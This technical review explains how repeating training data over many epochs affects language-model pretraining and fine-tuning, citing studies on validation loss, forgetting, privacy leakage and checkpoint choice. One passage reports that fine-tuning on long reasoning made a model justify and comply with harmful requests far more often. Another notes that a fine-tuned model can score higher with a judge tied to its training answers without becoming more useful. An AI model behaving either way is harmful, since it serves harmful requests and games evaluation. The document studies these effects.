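In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining. Pretraining loss was higher than with the best schedule that lowered the rate, by 0.071 for a one-billion-parameter model and 0.127 for an eight-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, however, average benchmark scores were 0.3 and 1.1 points better, respectively. The 0.3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

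Watts and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens after its main pretraining, using an optimiser that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. When the model was then fine-tuned on mathematics, it lost 31% less general ability than it did with the standard optimiser.

Weight decay can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 140 tokens per parameter. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the validation loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. They caution that for very large models or much longer training, the benefit of a lower pretraining loss may outweigh this gain.

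### What to monitor when text repeats

A developer who trains on repeated text should plot a separate validation curve for each source, because an average dominated by web pages can hide a rising loss on code. From the second epoch on, the developer also needs to score a fixed sample of training text the same way as the validation set.

The gap between the two sets shows how much the model has retained, but a small gap isn't a goal in itself. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, replaying text several times in a row almost closed the gap but made the held-out loss much worse, perhaps because the model forgot each portion once training moved on to the next. It helps to record how many tokens ago the model was last trained on each sampled passage. If it still predicts a passage much better than new text when the next repeat is due, a longer interval between repeats is worth trying.

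Benchmarks should include the kind of task the model will be used for. For a model that will write programs, the developer should run its programs against tests at several checkpoints rather than rely on multiple-choice questions. Repeating the training text also increases the risk from contamination, because the model is more likely to memorise any benchmark questions in that text.

When the validation loss starts to rise, the developer should save that checkpoint and check the other measures before stopping. If scores on the intended task are still rising by more than their standard error, continuing is reasonable, unless people will use the model's probabilities. If the scores are flat, more epochs only use more compute and increase memorisation.

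If others will fine-tune the model, the developer can run short fine-tuning trials from several checkpoints at several learning rates, measuring performance on both the new task and the old abilities. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate that still performs well on the new task. To decide between four and eight epochs for the next large run, the developer should train one smaller model for four epochs and another for eight, each on a complete schedule and with the same ratio of unique tokens to parameters as the large model.

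## Fine-tuning language models for many epochs

Developers usually have much less data for fine-tuning a language model than for pretraining it, so they often train on the same example prompts and answers several times. The validation loss then tends to rise after an epoch or two, as it can when pretraining text is repeated, but the model's answers may still be improving.

### Early reports

To build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch. But further epochs improved human ratings and the scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The team therefore chose the final checkpoint by its reward-model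 score on the validation prompts.

To train the reward model, people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, this repetition made the reward model overfit within a single epoch. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update greatly improved its validation loss and accuracy.

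In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples for 15 epochs. The quality of its answers did not correlate with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. They picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts. The learning rate fell tenfold over the run, so later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in number of epochs.

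*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) replaced the hand-picking with a language model judge. After each of 15 epochs, the judge compared the model's answers on 100 held-out prompts with reference answers. The checkpoint with the most wins, from epoch 11, had a win rate of 29.77% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the checkpoint chosen by held-out loss had 16.5%.

### Many examples once or a few examples many times

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues tested repetition more systematically in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Their training answers included long chains of reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens before the final answer. They fixed the number of weight updates at 51,200, with one example per update, so a run could use 51,200 examples once or 400 examples 128 times. Each run started from the same pretrained model and had its own complete learning-rate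 schedule.

The table shows average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, with 30 problems from each year. It also shows training-token accuracy, the share of answer tokens that the model ranks as most likely, measured on 200 training examples.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B: score | Olmo3-7B: training tokens | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: training tokens | Qwen3-4B: score | Qwen3-4B: training tokens |
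|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 15.0% | 76.6% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 25.4% | 84.2% | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 33.4% | 91.6% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 37.6% | 97.7% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 36.2% | 100% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 30.4% | 100% | 12.4% | 100% |

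Olmo3-7B's score more than doubled between one epoch and 32, although its validation loss rose substantially. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned each model's learning rate on the one-epoch run, so any bias in the comparison probably favours that run. They used only one seed and AIME has few problems, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the large early gain appears in all three models.

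The fixed budget makes the later declines harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B fell from 29.1% at eight epochs to 12.4% at 128, but the 128-epoch run had a sixteenth as many examples. The fall could come from too much repetition, too little variety or both.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar advantage with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They compared three ways of spending 640 updates on mathematical reasoning:

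| Examples | Epochs | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

Training repeatedly on a small set worked better than a single pass through the large one. Repeating the large set worked better still, but it took about eight times as much computation as either alternative. New examples therefore still help when the developer has enough compute to repeat them too.

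### How much of the gain comes from finishing the answer

Kopiczko and colleagues cut off each answer at 30,000 tokens, and many answers from the models trained for one epoch were still unfinished at that point. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. An unfinished answer usually counts as wrong because it contains no final result.

Accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy among those that do. These are Olmo3-7B's results from a separate analysis of GPQA, with four answers to each of 198 questions:

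| Epochs | Finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Overall accuracy tripled from one epoch to 16, but accuracy among finished answers fell slightly. If the one-epoch model had guessed at random among GPQA's four options whenever it failed to finish, its score would have risen to 30.6%, closing about 17 of the 27 points between it and the 16-epoch model.

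That doesn't prove that repetition left the reasoning unchanged. The one-epoch model may have finished mostly easy questions, in which case 43.0% on those could reflect weaker reasoning than 40.6% on nearly all the questions. Guessing also can't explain much of the gain on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Another experiment suggests that the models learned how to carry out and finish a long solution more than they learned new facts. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The model scored 29.3% on GPQA and 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 23.4% and 37.3% after training on correct solutions. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more useful. The researchers think repetition may bring out abilities the pretrained model already has, but they leave the cause open.

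### Training-token accuracy as a stopping signal

Scores stopped improving around when the models had memorised their training answers. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore propose adding epochs until training-token accuracy levels off. Measuring this accuracy requires no new labelled data, and it depended mainly on the number of epochs, not the number of examples.

Waiting for training-token accuracy to reach 100% can mean training too long, especially with a small model. Qwen3-4B did best at 96.1%, and its score was 3.4 points lower at 99.9%. Qwen3-8B did best at 97.7%. Once accuracy reaches 100%, it can't distinguish 32 epochs from 128, although Qwen3-4B's score nearly halved between them. Accuracy above about 95% is a good reason to start testing the model's answers more often, but it doesn't show that the answers are good, because networks can also fit random labels perfectly.

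Answer length is another easily measured signal. In Ren and colleagues' runs, answers grew much longer early in training and then gradually became shorter. Scores tended to be lowest when answers were longest. On several tests outside mathematics, scores fell below the untuned model's before rising above them. Someone who tested only an early checkpoint might have concluded that fine-tuning had failed.

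Ren and colleagues also tried to make Qwen3-14B overfit. Scores mostly held or improved over 16 epochs with a falling learning rate. With a constant rate twice the usual level, scores eventually dropped on most tests, including mathematics, and answers became longer again. Model size also mattered, since a version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test under the default eight-epoch schedule.

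### Business tasks and lost instruction-following

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) studied four tasks from customers of their employer, Baseten. The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with 5,000 examples per task. They tried full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each run lasted one, two, four or eight epochs and had its own complete learning-rate schedule.

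Validation loss reached its minimum within about two epochs for every combination of model, method and task. By eight epochs, it had risen by 40–120% on the harder tasks. A language model scored the answers against criteria the customer had approved, and these scores did not follow the loss.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the scores improved. According to its results section, they held or rose through eight epochs, but according to its introduction and conclusion, judged quality did not improve. A follow-up with more training data doesn't resolve this, because it used only 50 task prompts per checkpoint, which gives a standard error of about seven points at a score of 50%. The safest reading is that task quality did not generally fall after two epochs, and that any further gain is uncertain.

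The judge also wasn't independent of the training data. To create each training answer, a model wrote a draft, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed the task's evaluation. The same evaluation then scored the fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model could therefore score higher by copying its training answers more closely, without becoming more useful by other standards. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this, and used IFEval, a separate test of following instructions, as a cross-check.

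On IFEval, scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations. The steepest reported drop was for Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on a customer-support task, from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. The untuned model had scored 0.78, so nearly all of the drop in this case came after the second epoch, although O'Neill and colleagues say that most of the overall drop comes from fine-tuning at all. Scores fell about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

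The learning rate may be partly responsible. In a single test on the support task, training for eight epochs at a constant rate gave an IFEval score of 0.15, compared with 0.39 when the rate decayed. The validation losses were almost the same, at 0.13 and 0.14, so they did not reveal this difference.

### Different tests of what the model has kept

Kopiczko and colleagues found no extra forgetting from repetition. MMLU scores fell less after many epochs on 200 examples than after one epoch on increasingly large sets. But they scored MMLU by the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers. A model can keep the knowledge needed for that test and still lose the ability to follow instructions about the form of its answers, which is closer to what IFEval measures.

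The starting model also matters, because one that already follows instructions well has more of that ability to lose. Ren and colleagues began with a version of Qwen3-14B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after one pass through 20,000 examples, but rose to 68.9% after eight passes with the larger batches.

A model can improve on many tasks and still get much worse in another respect. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematical reasoning made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, which tests of mathematics, science and programming alone would not have revealed. After this training, 67.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses to harmful requests contained justifications for answering, such as an educational purpose, up from 6.3% before. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same problems without the long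 reasoning.

### When lower loss does mean better answers

O'Neill and colleagues also found that validation loss can be a good guide to answer quality. They compared 224 models fine-tuned for one epoch with different learning rates and batch sizes. They grouped the runs by model, task and fine-tuning method, then ranked the runs in each group by loss and by judged quality. When they pooled the four tasks, the rank correlation ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with better answers.

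This is consistent with their results for longer training. In the one-epoch comparison, a high loss often meant a run had learned the task badly, perhaps because its learning rate was unsuitable. In the comparison across epochs, much of the increase in loss came after the model had learned the task. Developers can therefore use validation loss to choose a learning rate for a fixed number of epochs, but they need other measures to choose the number of epochs.

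Loss was also unreliable for comparing different families of models. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, but the judges gave the Llama models lower scores.

### Why reference answers are a poor guide

For a prompt x and a reference answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the validation loss is

−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the reference answer's earlier tokens. When it answers a user, it continues from its own earlier tokens, and one bad choice can lead to text unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

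Extra training can make a model more confident, and so less likely to produce a token that ruins its answer. If the chance of such an error falls from 1 in 2,000 tokens to 1 in 10,000, the chance of completing a 5,000-token answer without one rises from 8% to 61%. The same confidence can increase the loss on reference answers that use different wording.

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the models' accuracy on mathematics and programming rose from the first epoch to the fifth and then levelled off. The paper suggests exposure bias as the likely reason some overfitting helped. This explanation is plausible, but the rise in accuracy doesn't test it directly.

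A prompt can also have many good answers, but the loss depends only on the reference answer. Suppose half of the reference answers begin "The result is" and half begin "We get". The loss on this choice is 0.69 for a model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5, but averages 2.31 for a model that gives one opening 0.99 and the other 0.01. Users may not care which opening they get. Temperature scaling would reduce this kind of loss, but it would also make the model's sampled text more varied, which may not help.

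The loss is an average over tokens, but some tokens matter far more than others. For example, suppose a 5,000-token answer should end with a stop marker, and the model's probability for that marker falls from 0.9 to 0.05. The average loss rises by only 0.0006, but the model will now usually keep writing when it should stop.

Validation loss can also fall while a model gets worse at its task. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on people's comments and labels for the positions they expressed. After one epoch, the average validation loss had fallen from 4.35 to 2.51, but the best checkpoints, chosen by a validation score for the labels, identified people's positions correctly in only 19.5% of test cases, compared with 27.8% for the untuned model. The fine-tuned models got better at predicting the wording of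 comments, but they sometimes gave an unusable label or none at all.

### When extra epochs hurt

O'Neill and colleagues advise adding new examples and staying near two epochs, while Kopiczko and colleagues recommend many more epochs. Their results agree on validation loss. O'Neill and colleagues found that replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 new examples lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Kopiczko and colleagues also found a higher loss with more repetition, but their models needed the repetition to learn to finish long solutions. O'Neill and colleagues excluded only four of their 224 one-epoch models for failing too often to end their answers, so repetition had less to correct.

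In other studies, a few epochs were already too many. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tuned models to write programs and measured pass@100, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. On one benchmark, validation loss was 0.409, 0.389 and 0.444 after epochs one, two and three. The third epoch gave the worst results on both benchmarks, and the epoch with the lowest loss was among the best. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time gains little from 100 attempts, so overconfidence probably lowers pass@100 more than it lowers accuracy with one attempt.

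A training set can also repeat the same fact within a single epoch. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to store the contents of large document collections as questions and answers. Accuracy for most models peaked at the second epoch, then stayed level or fell slightly. The training sets had 660,000 to 1.6 million question-answer pairs, many derived from earlier pairs, so each fact could appear several times in one epoch.

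Extra epochs also weaken privacy. *TRAP* (2026) compared models stopped at their lowest validation loss with models trained for longer, in 35 configurations. Leakage measures based directly on secrets in the training text got worse with longer training in 91% to 94% of the configurations. For two runs of a larger model, the validation losses after one and two epochs differed by less than 0.02, but leakage differed by about a factor of two.

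### When reinforcement learning comes next

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The best checkpoint to deploy directly may be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning.

One model might solve half of a set of problems every time and never solve the others, while a second model solves every problem in 40% of its attempts. The first has the higher accuracy on a single attempt, 50% against 40%. But the second can improve on all of the problems through reinforcement learning, which has no successes to reinforce on the problems that the first never solves.

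In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and compared their scores after fine-tuning with their scores after reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned for eight epochs scored higher than models fine-tuned on the same examples for two epochs, but then did worse after reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

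A rising validation loss was a useful warning here. Predictions based on the loss and on pass@k for a large number of attempts k were much more accurate than those based on the fine-tuned score alone. Kang and colleagues suggest ruling out any model with both a lower score and a higher loss than another. They don't advise against all repetition. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

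*EvoLM* (2025) found that scores on the trained tasks levelled off at around eight epochs, and that reinforcement learning added less to heavily fine-tuned models. The smaller gain doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning did harm, since a better model has less room to improve. The final scores in Kang and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence of harm. *SignalReasoner* (2026) argued that too much fine-tuning limited the model's ability to explore, and started reinforcement learning from an intermediate checkpoint instead.

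### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

Before training, the developer sets aside validation and test prompts, scores the untuned model and decides how much general ability the tuned model may lose. If a language model helped select or revise the training answers, a different model or people should score at least some of the results.

The developer then trains for one, two, four and eight epochs, ideally in separate runs with complete schedules. For each resulting model, three measures are needed:

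- **Validation loss** on held-out reference answers, computed separately for each kind of task.
- **Task score** on answers that the model generates with the settings users will get, along with the share of answers that finish and their average length.
- **Retained general ability**, including instruction-following, knowledge, refusal of harmful requests and any other task the model must still do. O'Neill and colleagues found that training on one task lowered scores on their other three by 0.05 to 0.44.

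In an invented example, the untuned model scores 78% on the general test, and the developer accepts a drop of up to five percentage points.

| Epochs | Validation loss | Task score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 61% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 66% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 71% | 74% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 72% | 58% |

Loss is lowest after two epochs and the task score is highest after eight. The eight-epoch model fails the limit on general ability, so the choice is between two and four epochs. Suppose the task score comes from 500 prompts, and the four-epoch model passes 65 prompts that the two-epoch model fails but fails 40 that the two-epoch model passes. The gain of five points is then about two and a half paired standard errors, which is fairly good evidence for four epochs.

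If the gain had been only one point, two epochs would be better, because the loss is lower and the model has had less opportunity to memorise private text. If reinforcement learning comes next, the developer should also compare pass@k for the two models and, if possible, run a short trial of reinforcement learning on each.
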